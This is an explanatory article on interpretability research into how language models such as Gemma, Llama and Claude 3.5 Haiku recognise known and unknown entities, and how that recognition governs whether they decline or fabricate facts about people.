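# How language models represent whether an entity is real, and why it matters for false claims about people

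## What it means for a model to know a name

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then adjust it to answer questions as a chat assistant. Suppose a user asks the assistant "Who is [name]?" about each of four names: Michael Jordan, the basketball player; that of a footballer in a lower Polish league, whom a few local match reports mention; Harry Potter; and Roman Lewandowicz. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) gives the last as an example of an invented name, one that researchers make up, that is well formed in Polish, and that is meant to refer to nobody.

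A model can write a fluent biographical paragraph about all four. The one on Jordan will probably be mostly true, and the one on Potter will probably match the novels. The paragraphs on the footballer and Lewandowicz will likely consist of fabrications, which are specific false statements that the model makes up and presents as fact.

A fabrication about Lewandowicz may hurt nobody, but one about the footballer can hurt a real person. Biographies in the training text mention birthplaces, careers and sometimes convictions, so an invented biography can accuse a real person of a crime. Readers have little chance of noticing, because a false sentence has the same grammar and confident tone as a true one, and people mostly ask about strangers because they do not already know the answer. People with little written about them are especially vulnerable, because the model has few facts to draw on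 and readers have few pages to check against. Some people have already gone to court over such text.

### Four questions behind one request

Whether a model "knows" a name is really several questions, and the four names come out differently on them.

| Name | Does the bearer exist? | Was the name common in the training text? | Does the model treat it as fiction? | Can the model say who it is? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
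| Michael Jordan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lower-league footballer | Yes | Hardly | It should not | Rarely |
| Harry Potter | Only as a character | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a character |
| Roman Lewandowicz | Presumably not | No | Hard to predict | No |

Inspecting a model cannot settle whether an entity exists, because existence is a fact about the world. Researchers also have trouble establishing whether something exists. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) count a made-up term as non-existent if an exact search of 3.4 billion documents finds no match, but they concede that some such terms may exist anyway. A web search of a subset flagged 4.6% as existing. The problem is worse for names of people. *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (2026) uses 400 fictional Poles whose first names and surnames were drawn separately from government lists, and it would be surprising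 if none of those combinations belonged to a living person. The instructions for building *MemoReason* (2026), a test set that swaps real entities for fictional ones, forbid ordinary human names, even in new combinations.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) defines familiarity as the likelihood that a model encountered related claims or entities during training. Outsiders can seldom search the training text, so they estimate familiarity from stand-ins such as fame or Wikipedia page visits. A model can be familiar with an entity that isn't real, such as Bikini Bottom, the cartoon town that Dies and colleagues use as an example, and unfamiliar with a real one, such as the footballer.

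A model treats a name as fiction if it classifies the name as fictional, rightly or wrongly. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, distinguish real entities such as Princess Diana, famous fictional ones such as the Millennium Falcon, and wholly made-up ones such as "Orrenhaus Labs". To measure how the model classifies a name, they give it a line like "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) use the same measure in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. This measure has no option for "never heard of it", so a real person could score low on "real" merely for being obscure.

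Whether a model can answer depends on the particular question. A model may have Jordan's sport right and his schoolteachers wrong. Brzezinka (2026) points out in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* that a model can also register that somebody exists and hold no usable facts about them. The wording of the question matters too. Jung and Gonen distinguish asking whether a thing exists from asking where or when it happened, because the second kind of question presupposes existence. For example, "When did Roman Lewandowicz retire?" presupposes that he had a career.

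Whether an entity is called "known" or "unknown" depends more on whether the model can answer questions about it than on whether it exists. A known entity is a person, place or work about which the model can recall correct facts, and an unknown entity is one about which it can recall none, whether or not it exists. Harry Potter is therefore known, and the footballer is unknown. Each study uses its own test to separate the two, and many simply assume that famous names are known and obscure ones are not.

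### Why an obscure person and an invented name look alike

A model stores what it has learned about people in its parameters, a fixed set of numbers that training adjusted a little with each passage of text, and has no separate list of people to look up. A name that appears thousands of times in the training text leaves a strong trace in the parameters, but one that appears twice may leave almost none. Most names are rare. In the training corpus that *LMEnt* (2025) describes, about 3.2 million entities have between one and ten hyperlinks pointing to them, and only 13,000 have more than a thousand.

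Rarity matters so much because biographical facts are arbitrary. Neither a person nor a model can work out a stranger's date of birth from general principles. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves a related theorem about calibrated models, meaning roughly those whose probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. If no single fact is very probable, such a model generates false arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training data, even if the data contain no errors. If a fifth of the facts occur only once, we should expect a false-fact rate of about a fifth. The theorem covers a model that has had only its first round of training, and later training can lower the rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the argument to questions and answers, and notes that models seldom make mistakes about often-repeated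 facts, such as Einstein's birthday.

So the footballer's name and "Roman Lewandowicz" give the model much the same information. Both consist of common Polish name parts and suggest a Polish man, but neither is linked to many facts. The model's internal states for the two names may still differ. The footballer may have left a faint trace in the model, and an invented name can have an odd combination of letters that affects the internal state, a complication that Brzezinka measures.

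The right response to both names is to decline. "I have no reliable information about this person" is true of both the footballer and Lewandowicz, while "No such person exists" would be a false claim about the footballer. Declining for lack of knowledge is a knowledge refusal, as opposed to a refusal on safety grounds. It requires the model to have some indication that it has no facts to offer, but not to determine whether the person exists.

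Many chat products now search the web before they answer, and Jung and Gonen observe that this often helps models decline to answer when the search finds nothing. Searching helps less when a rare name returns a few loosely related pages, and in some settings privacy or cost rules it out.

### How a fact gets from the name to the answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. GPT-2, for instance, splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers.

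Each layer has two parts, or sublayers. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a weight for the current token and for every token before it, and, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, a token with a high weight contributes heavily to the updated vector. The other part is the MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one token position at a time and carries nothing across. Leaving out some minor terms, Geva and colleagues write a layer's work as

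$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the attention heads add, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP sublayer adds. Each token position therefore has a running total that every layer reads and adds to, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, around 50,000 of them in GPT-2. The model can't leave the next token blank, so it produces "I don't know" only if those words are probable enough, as with any other text.

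A model recalls a fact in roughly three steps. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example, a sentence about Michael Jordan that should end in "basketball".

1. The name comes together at its last token. Tokens can draw only on what stands before them, so "Michael" cannot take anything from "Jordan". An attention head copies "Michael" forward to the "Jordan" position, which then holds the whole name. Until that happens, "Jordan" could as well be the country.
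2. MLP sublayers at that position add facts that go with the name, the sport among them.
3. The rest of the sentence has meanwhile shaped the vector at the answer position, so that it represents a request for a sport. Attention heads in later layers look back from there to the name and carry the requested fact across.

Geva and colleagues established this by disabling parts of GPT-2 and GPT-J and measuring the effects. When they stopped the final token from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Cancelling the early MLP sublayers at the name's last token removed about 88% of the related words they could otherwise read there, while cancelling the attention sublayers removed less than 30%. Attention heads extracted the answer in about 70% of predictions, so the models usually follow the three steps, but not always.

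Later work has kept this outline but found that the details are more complicated. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the canonical picture, but lists several mechanisms whose contributions add up. The location also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) places recall in the MLP layers of Meta's Llama models and in the early attention layers of Alibaba's Qwen models.

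Geva and colleagues studied only questions that the models answered correctly, so their work doesn't show what happens with an unknown name. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) offers a clue. It describes "relation heads", which attend to the kind of fact the sentence requires and largely ignore the name. If the sentence requires a sport, they raise the probability of sports in general, whoever the person is, although the effect may be weaker in larger models. With Jordan, the facts attached to the name single out the right sport. With Lewandowicz, little is attached at the second step, but the relation heads still raise the probability of sports, so a plausible one becomes the most likely answer. For a model to decline instead, something in its internal state must distinguish the two cases. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified candidates called recognition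 features, which are internal directions active mainly on known entities or mainly on unknown ones.

### Tools for looking inside

A feature is a pattern in a model's internal state that corresponds to one recognisable concept. Single neurons are a poor guide to concepts because each helps represent many. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described features for cities and individual people such as Rosalind Franklin in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024).

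A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that finds features by learning to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Many of these directions have a readable meaning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that many others may be illusory or play no part in the model's behaviour, so a feature that activates on famous names so far shows only a correlation.

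A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal state, such as whether a name is famous or invented. A familiarity score is a probe's output used to estimate how well the model knows an entity, before the model answers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but this is again only a correlation. The model may not use the information, or the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the property, such as unusual spelling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats probes as useful clues that need to be combined with causal tests.

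One such test is steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's internal state while it runs and see whether its behaviour changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a "politeness" direction that alters the style of the replies. Since the prompt and parameters stay the same, researchers can attribute a change in behaviour to the added direction, provided that an arbitrary direction of the same size does not have the same effect. Disabling a component, as Geva and colleagues did, also provides causal evidence. Brzezinka notes that steering shows that a direction can influence a model's decision to refuse, but that showing the decision ordinarily depends on that direction takes further evidence.

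AUROC, a score for detectors such as probes, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect, and 0.9 means the detector orders nine pairs in ten correctly. AUROC doesn't measure causation. It also doesn't determine how often a product built on the detector would decline a question that the model would have answered correctly (a false abstention), because that depends on the threshold the developer sets.

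## Experiments on recognition features in Gemma and Llama

Ferrando and colleagues looked for recognition features in Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, small open models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated much of the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They released the study in November 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Several later experiments reuse its method, labels or features.

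### Sorting names into known and unknown

The researchers took 34,734 entities (7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs) from Wikidata, a free database of facts. Wikidata lists facts such as a player's birthplace, date of birth and teams, or a film's director and cast. The researchers turned these facts into unfinished sentences, like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had the model complete them. A program then compared each completion with Wikidata's answer, allowing for small spelling differences.

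An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers dropped the cases in between. They used half of the remaining entities to find features, a tenth to tune settings and the rest for testing.

These labels are noisy, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. A model can guess a city's country from the sound of its name, or know a song well and still miss the album and year. The entities also all come from a database of real things, so even the unknown ones are real, like the lower-league footballer and unlike Roman Lewandowicz. The researchers therefore selected features for separating what the model can recall from what it can't, and didn't select for whether the entity exists.

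### Finding the features

For each name, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token, where the model gathers what it has stored about the entity. They passed this vector through SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models. An SAE of this type computes

$$\mathrm{SAE}(x) = a(x)\,W_{dec} + b_{dec}, \qquad a(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(x\,W_{enc} + b_{enc})$$

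Here $x$ is the recorded vector. The learned parameters $W_{enc}$ and $b_{enc}$ convert it into one score for each feature in the dictionary. JumpReLU sets a score to zero if it falls below that feature's threshold $\theta$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged, which gives the activations $a(x)$. Each row of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. The SAE approximates $x$ by multiplying each direction by its activation and adding the results to a constant vector, $b_{dec}$.

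Ferrando and colleagues then gave every feature a separation score:

$$s^{known} = f^{known} - f^{unknown}$$

where $f^{known}$ is the share of known entities on which the feature is active at all, and $f^{unknown}$ is the same share for unknown entities. A score of 1 means that the feature is active on every known entity and on no unknown one. To find features for unknown entities, the researchers subtracted the other way round.

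A feature can score high without having much to do with knowledge. One that represents "NBA star" would separate famous players from obscure ones, but it would be useless for cities. The researchers therefore computed the score separately for each type of entity and judged a feature by its lowest score. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers for two features.

| Entity type | Feature A: active on known / unknown | Score of A | Feature B: active on known / unknown | Score of B |
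|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 95% / 5% | 0.90 | 70% / 20% | 0.50 |
| Films | 90% / 10% | 0.80 | 65% / 15% | 0.50 |
| Cities | 40% / 30% | 0.10 | 60% / 15% | 0.45 |
| Songs | 85% / 15% | 0.70 | 68% / 20% | 0.48 |
| **Lowest score** | | **0.10** | | **0.45** |

Feature A has the higher average (0.63 against 0.48), but it probably tracks something like celebrity in entertainment. Feature B ranks higher because it works moderately well for everything. The researchers also discarded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text.

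In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9 of 26. The most general features came from the middle layers, and Llama showed the same pattern. This fits the steps of recall described earlier, since a model has to put the name together before recognising it, and recognise it before later layers can act on the recognition.

### What the features respond to

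The best known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on "Michael Jordan", "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The best unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a supposed Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers selected this second feature using obscure real entities, but it also responds to misspelled and invented ones. It seems to indicate that the model has no stored information about the name, whether or not the entity is real.

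As a check, Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of them and the known-entity feature on 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% for Gemma 2 9B, and 76% and 13.4% for Llama. The unknown-entity feature was active more often than the known-entity feature in all three models, but in the Gemma models it was inactive on nearly half of the songs. Some new songs may share a title with something older, which would explain part of this. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, later measured the two Gemma 2 2B features on 800 entities from the original test set and found an AUROC of 0.87 for the known-entity feature and 0.75 for the unknown-entity feature.

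Spelling is a possible confounder, because obscure names tend to contain tokens that are hard to predict. If the features only responded to surprising tokens, their activity should correlate with the probability the model gave each token. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on general web text and found correlations between 0 and 0.07. That rules out the simplest version of the explanation, but it isn't a very strong test, because in Gemma 2 2B each feature is inactive on more than 99% of tokens, which leaves little activity to correlate. They also noticed that the unknown-entity feature tends to be active on less predictable tokens. A comparison among names alone would be more informative.

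### Steering refusals up and down

The steering experiments used the chat version of each model and ordinary questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?" A reply counted as a knowledge refusal if it contained a stock phrase, for instance about lacking access to real-time information. To steer, the researchers changed the residual stream to

$$x^{new} = x + \alpha d$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. They did this at the last token of the name and at the markers that close the user's message. In Gemma 2 2B they used strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector itself, so the push was larger than everything the model had computed up to that point.

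Without steering, Gemma 2 2B declined some of the 100 test questions about unknown entities. When the researchers added the unknown-entity feature, the model declined nearly all of them, across players, films, cities and songs. It even declined to give LeBron James's birthplace, which it correctly gave as Akron, Ohio, without steering.

The known-entity feature works in the opposite direction. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model for the birth date of Wilson Brown, a player they had made up, it normally replied that it had no access to such details. With the known-entity feature added, it called Brown a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. This example is not typical, because steering with the feature lowered refusals only slightly overall in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama.

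Results also depend heavily on the steering strength, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature doesn't always make the model more cautious. Ferrando and colleagues list the replies to a question about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model. Without steering, the model answered "Berlin, Germany". At a strength of 200 it declined to answer, and at 400 it said it couldn't find any information about him. At 500, still within the range used in the main experiment, it began to describe him as a professional soccer player. By 900 it was calling him Leo Barnhart, and at 1,100 it produced a garbled sentence about baseball.

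### Removing the direction altogether

Steering adds something to the model. The researchers also took something away, using a method called weight orthogonalization, which edits the parameters so that the model can no longer write anything along a chosen direction. For a direction $d$ of length 1 and a weight matrix $W$, the edit is

$$W^{new} = W - W d\,d^{\top}$$

The product $Wd$ gives the component of each row of $W$ along $d$, and the formula subtracts that component from the row. For example, if a row is (3, 4) and $d$ is (0, 1), the component is 4, so the edit subtracts (0, 4) and leaves (3, 0). The researchers applied this edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

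Removing the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B decline far fewer questions about unknown entities, and refusals fell in Llama too. This is better evidence than steering in one respect, because it doesn't push the model into an abnormal state. But it removes the direction in every layer and at every token, including places where the model may use it for something other than recognising names, such as wording the refusal.

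### Effects on attention to the name

To see how the features could affect recall, Ferrando and colleagues first used activation patching. They copied part of the model's internal state from a prompt about a known entity into a run on an unknown entity, and measured how much this restored the known entity's answer. This located Gemma's versions of the fact-carrying attention heads described earlier. Two of them, in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, extract words like "NBA", "Raptors" and "Clippers" from the name of the basketball player Kawhi Leonard.

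These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to the name, even when the name was famous, and adding the known-entity feature increased it. For the wider comparison across heads, the researchers added the features at much lower strengths (100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama) and compared each with ten random features. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random features in both Gemma models, and more than seven of them in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-ranked unknown-entity feature lowered it more than nine.

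This suggests one way recognition could influence an answer. If later heads attend less to the name, fewer stored facts reach the answer position, and the model has less information for a specific answer. Forcing the heads to attend to "Wilson Brown" doesn't supply any facts about him, so they can only move whatever the model loosely associates with the name to that position.

The features have less effect on the model's answers when a user asks directly whether it knows an entity. When asked "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", or the same question about another unknown entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes". Adding the known-entity feature slightly strengthened that leaning, and adding the unknown-entity feature to prompts about known entities shifted the model towards "no". A model can therefore have a usable recognition signal and still report it poorly.

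### Why features from the base model affect the chat model

The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, which has no chat fine-tuning. Their features nevertheless control refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism that already existed.

That is plausible, because recognising a name helps with predicting text. After "LeBron James was born in", the best prediction depends on a stored fact, while after an unfamiliar name it depends on general patterns. A recognition signal is therefore useful to a base model even before anyone trains it to decline. Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions fine-tuning data that encourage refusals to reduce fabrications, and such training may only have needed to connect the existing signal to phrases like "I don't have access".

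Evidence from other behaviours supports this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared fine-tuned models with their base versions neuron by neuron and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the base model had already learned. However, their models had been trained into hidden or harmful behaviours, not into declining questions about unfamiliar people. If the same holds for those refusals, developers can't expect refusal training alone to fix cases where the base model mistakes an obscure person for a familiar one, because the chat model would make the same mistake.

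### A separate feature for uncertainty

Since a model can recognise a name and still answer wrongly, Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict whether the answer to a question will be wrong. They used chat models, excluded questions the model declined to answer, and recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt, just before the answer starts.

For each feature, they computed a t-statistic, which is the difference between its average activation before correct answers and before wrong ones, divided by the standard error of that difference. As before, they judged features by their worst result across entity types. The best feature in Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B, predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

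In ordinary text, this feature is active in sentences about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It may represent the general idea that something is unknown. The finding is a correlation, and it doesn't cover people. The researchers left out the basketball players because Gemma 2B declined to answer almost every question about them.

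### Results in other models and languages

The largest model in the original study has 9 billion parameters, and the steering effects were already weaker at that size than at 2 billion. The only people in the study are basketball players, and the only facts about them are their birthplaces, dates of birth and teams, so it includes no private individuals or accusations.

In a later paper, *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the same kind of feature in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and again found it in the middle layers. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it did not make the model's refusals better matched to its knowledge. Removing 200 features at once raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reduced correct answers from 8% to none. Because the model answered so few of these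 questions correctly to begin with, the label "known" overstates its knowledge of these entities.

Whether steering works seems to depend on the model and on how researchers choose the direction. In Gemma 4 12B, Brzezinka could use steering to raise refusals about well-known people to 100% and lower refusals about unknown and invented people to zero. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), however, steering with the direction that detects fake entities pushes the model towards fabrication.

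Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, shows that a steered refusal can also be rather superficial. Steering along a single direction in the late layers made Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B begin every reply with the opening words of a refusal. But only about a third of Qwen's replies were actual refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without steering, worked equally well. In Gemma, 87% of the replies ended as refusals under very strong steering and 30–40% under weaker steering. Steering Qwen in the opposite direction turned most refusals into fabrications but left correct answers intact, so the direction appears to control how the reply starts and not what the model knows.

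Qwen3-1.7B also differs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines by default unless recognition of a name suppresses that response. In Kazei's test, all 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals concerned events after its training data ended, and nearly all questions about such events mention a year. It never declined questions about obscure facts from before that date, although it got two thirds of them wrong. Kazei found no distinct feature for fabrication in this model and concluded that it attempts an answer and gets the fact wrong.

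The language of the prompt may also matter. One small experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 2B added the features that are active for Michael Jordan, but not for an invented "Michael Batkin", to the prompt about Batkin. In English, adding them at double their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. In Arabic, the method worked at normal strength but failed at double strength, although a version with the Eiffel Tower still worked. The experiment covered only three entities, so this is only a hint that results from English don't apply directly to other languages. The method also moves thousands of features specific to Jordan, so it tests transplanting facts more than recognition. Removing all of these features hurt the correct answer for Jordan no more than removing the same number of random features.

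### Whether the model normally relies on these features

Steering alone can't show whether a model normally relies on a feature, so Che and Li ran further tests on the same two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

They first repeated the original steering with 400 new questions about unknown entities, and refusals rose from 33% to 79%. The 79% comes from a language model that judged each reply by its meaning and counted hesitant answers as answers. The original method, which matched stock phrases, would have given 92%. Steering therefore does increase refusals, but by less than first reported.

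Che and Li then compared steering strengths. On ordinary questions about unknown entities, the unknown-entity feature has a median score of about 5 and never exceeds 32. The original steering raises it to about 118. When Che and Li set it to 15.5, a high score within the normal range, at the name's last token, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, and the true effect could be zero. Setting it to 118 at that token raised refusals by 12 points. The original steering, which also steers the tokens after the name, raised them by 46 points. Much of the original effect may therefore come from interfering close to the start of the reply, which would fit Kazei's results.

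The known-entity feature did no better in a test with two names for the same thing. For example, the model answers questions about the game *Battlefield Play4Free* more accurately than questions that use the abbreviation "BFP4F". Over 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole internal state from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the known-entity feature's value did not raise it.

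Che and Li also swapped feature values within 148 matched pairs of questions, each with one question about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. The model declined the questions about unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often. Setting the unknown-entity feature in each known-entity question to its value in the partner question reproduced 12% of that gap, and the reverse swap removed 7%. Swapping the known-entity feature instead reproduced 5% and removed 20%. With so few pairs, none of these effects is clearly different from zero, but a feature responsible for most of the gap should have produced a clear effect.

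A difference in scope may explain why this result appears to contradict the weight orthogonalization experiment, where removing the unknown-entity direction sharply reduced refusals. Che and Li changed one layer at one token, while the original study removed the direction everywhere. Scope made a large difference when Che and Li tested another direction, which governs whether the model follows an instruction not to answer. Setting that direction to zero in one place lowered refusals by 5 points, and removing it everywhere lowered them by 45.

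Recognition seems to affect refusals at normal strengths, but a single SAE feature captures it poorly. Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the difference between the average internal states for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known entities the values of unknown ones along this direction reproduced 89% of the gap in refusals, so the signal was nearly sufficient to produce the gap. It was not necessary, since the reverse swap removed only 7% of the gap, perhaps because other parts of the model compensate. In Gemma 2 2B the figures were 27% and 61%, which makes the signal closer to necessary there, but not sufficient.

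Researchers also dispute whether SAE features are a better unit of analysis than single neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), on the other hand, found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

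## Tracing how a name leads to an answer or a refusal

The experiments on Gemma and Llama started from a candidate feature and tested what it did. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, instead started from a word that a model had produced and traced which features had led to it. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Part of the study concerns questions about people, including one where the model recognised a researcher's name and credited him with a paper he didn't write.

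### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model produced one token. Its nodes are mostly features that were active on the prompt, and its arrows show how much each feature raised or lowered the activity of later features or the probability of the output.

To get features they could label, Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE with a dictionary of 30 million features. Unlike an SAE, it learns to reproduce what the MLP sublayers compute, so its features can replace the neurons in the calculation. The copy is imperfect, so the researchers correct it for each prompt by adding an error term that nobody can interpret. They also reuse the original model's attention weights without explaining them, so a graph can show that information moved from a name to the answer position, but not why the attention heads moved it. Finally, the researchers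 delete the minor nodes and arrows and group similar features by hand.

For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" likely. Since the graph describes the copy, it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

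### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without chat formatting. Batkin is an invented name, and the model continued with "Pickleball". That is a reasonable prediction, because the name of a sport usually follows such words in the training text. When the researchers asked the chat assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

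The graph for the first word of the apology contains two competing pathways. In one, features related to sport raise the probability of naming a sport, whoever the person is, much like the relation heads described earlier. The other runs through a group of "can't answer" features, which are also active in other texts where an assistant disputes a question's premise or admits that it lacks information. The second pathway is stronger for the Batkin question, so the reply starts with an apology.

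The "can't answer" features receive input from two groups of features. The first group is active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so the chat format alone pushes the model towards declining. The second group, the "unknown name" features, receives input from the separate tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names. Neither group depends on a check that Batkin is unknown. The graph suggests that the model treats every name as unfamiliar unless something overrides this.

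When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, all of which are weaker or inactive. "Basketball" then receives support from both the Jordan features and the general pathway that favours any sport. When the question is about Batkin, only the general pathway supports an answer.

Interventions on the original model mostly fit this account. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

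Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls it counter-intuitive that the model declines to answer by default. In this circuit, the model answers when a recognition signal stops it from declining, so it can fabricate an answer if that signal is active when it shouldn't be.

### A familiar name without the requested fact

Lindsey and colleagues found a natural example when they asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model replied that he might be a researcher but that it had no reliable information about a specific paper.

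The graph for Batson looks much like the one for Batkin. The chat format and two features that seem to represent unknown names activate the "can't answer" group, and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan question are active. When the researchers turned on those known-answer features, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model made up an answer. The effect grew as the researchers increased the activation.

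For Karpathy, several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active without any intervention, although less so than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model declined. The wrong answer therefore seems to come about as follows:

1. The model recognises Karpathy's name and associates it with deep learning.
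2. Recognition activates general known-entity and known-answer features, which are not specific to his papers.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model starts to answer.
4. It now needs a title. It has no reliable link between Karpathy and a particular paper, so a famous title from his field becomes the most probable continuation.

The name "known answer" is only the researchers' label, and such features were active here even though the model did not produce a correct answer. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the circuit reflects what the model knows or only a guess about what it is likely to know, based on who the question is about.

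When a model is asked for a biography, recognizing the name can switch off refusal even if the model doesn't know the facts requested. A biography covers many facts, such as a birthplace, an employer and perhaps a criminal record. The model may have stored only one of them, but the name is equally familiar for all of them. People with a moderate public profile may therefore be at particular risk. If a few match reports make the lower-league footballer's name familiar enough, the model can use "footballer" and "Poland" to make up a plausible club and date of birth. The associations can also be harmful. A crime reporter's name, for instance, appears repeatedly next to descriptions of crimes.

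The Karpathy example doesn't quite show this. Anthropic says such a misfire can occur when Claude "recognizes a name but doesn't know anything else about that ...", but the model had information about Karpathy's field and used it in its wrong answer. Karpathy was a known entity about whom the model lacked one fact. The model correctly refused to answer about Batson, the more obscure of the two. Lindsey and colleagues did not trace an invented biography of an obscure person, so the account of the footballer is an extrapolation.

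### How much the interventions prove

Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline to answer. Lindsey and colleagues also had to use interventions that were large compared with the features' normal activity, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Che and Li found the same problem in Gemma 2 2B, where strong steering changed refusals but steering within the normal range hardly did. Nobody seems to have run their tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing features can be just as unnatural as activating them. In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which goes further than switching them off. If they treated Karpathy's features the same way, the resulting refusal doesn't prove that the model would have declined if it had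 merely failed to recognise the name.

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is also automatic, because the method holds the altered features fixed up to a chosen layer. Effects on other features before that layer must therefore match the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's replies.

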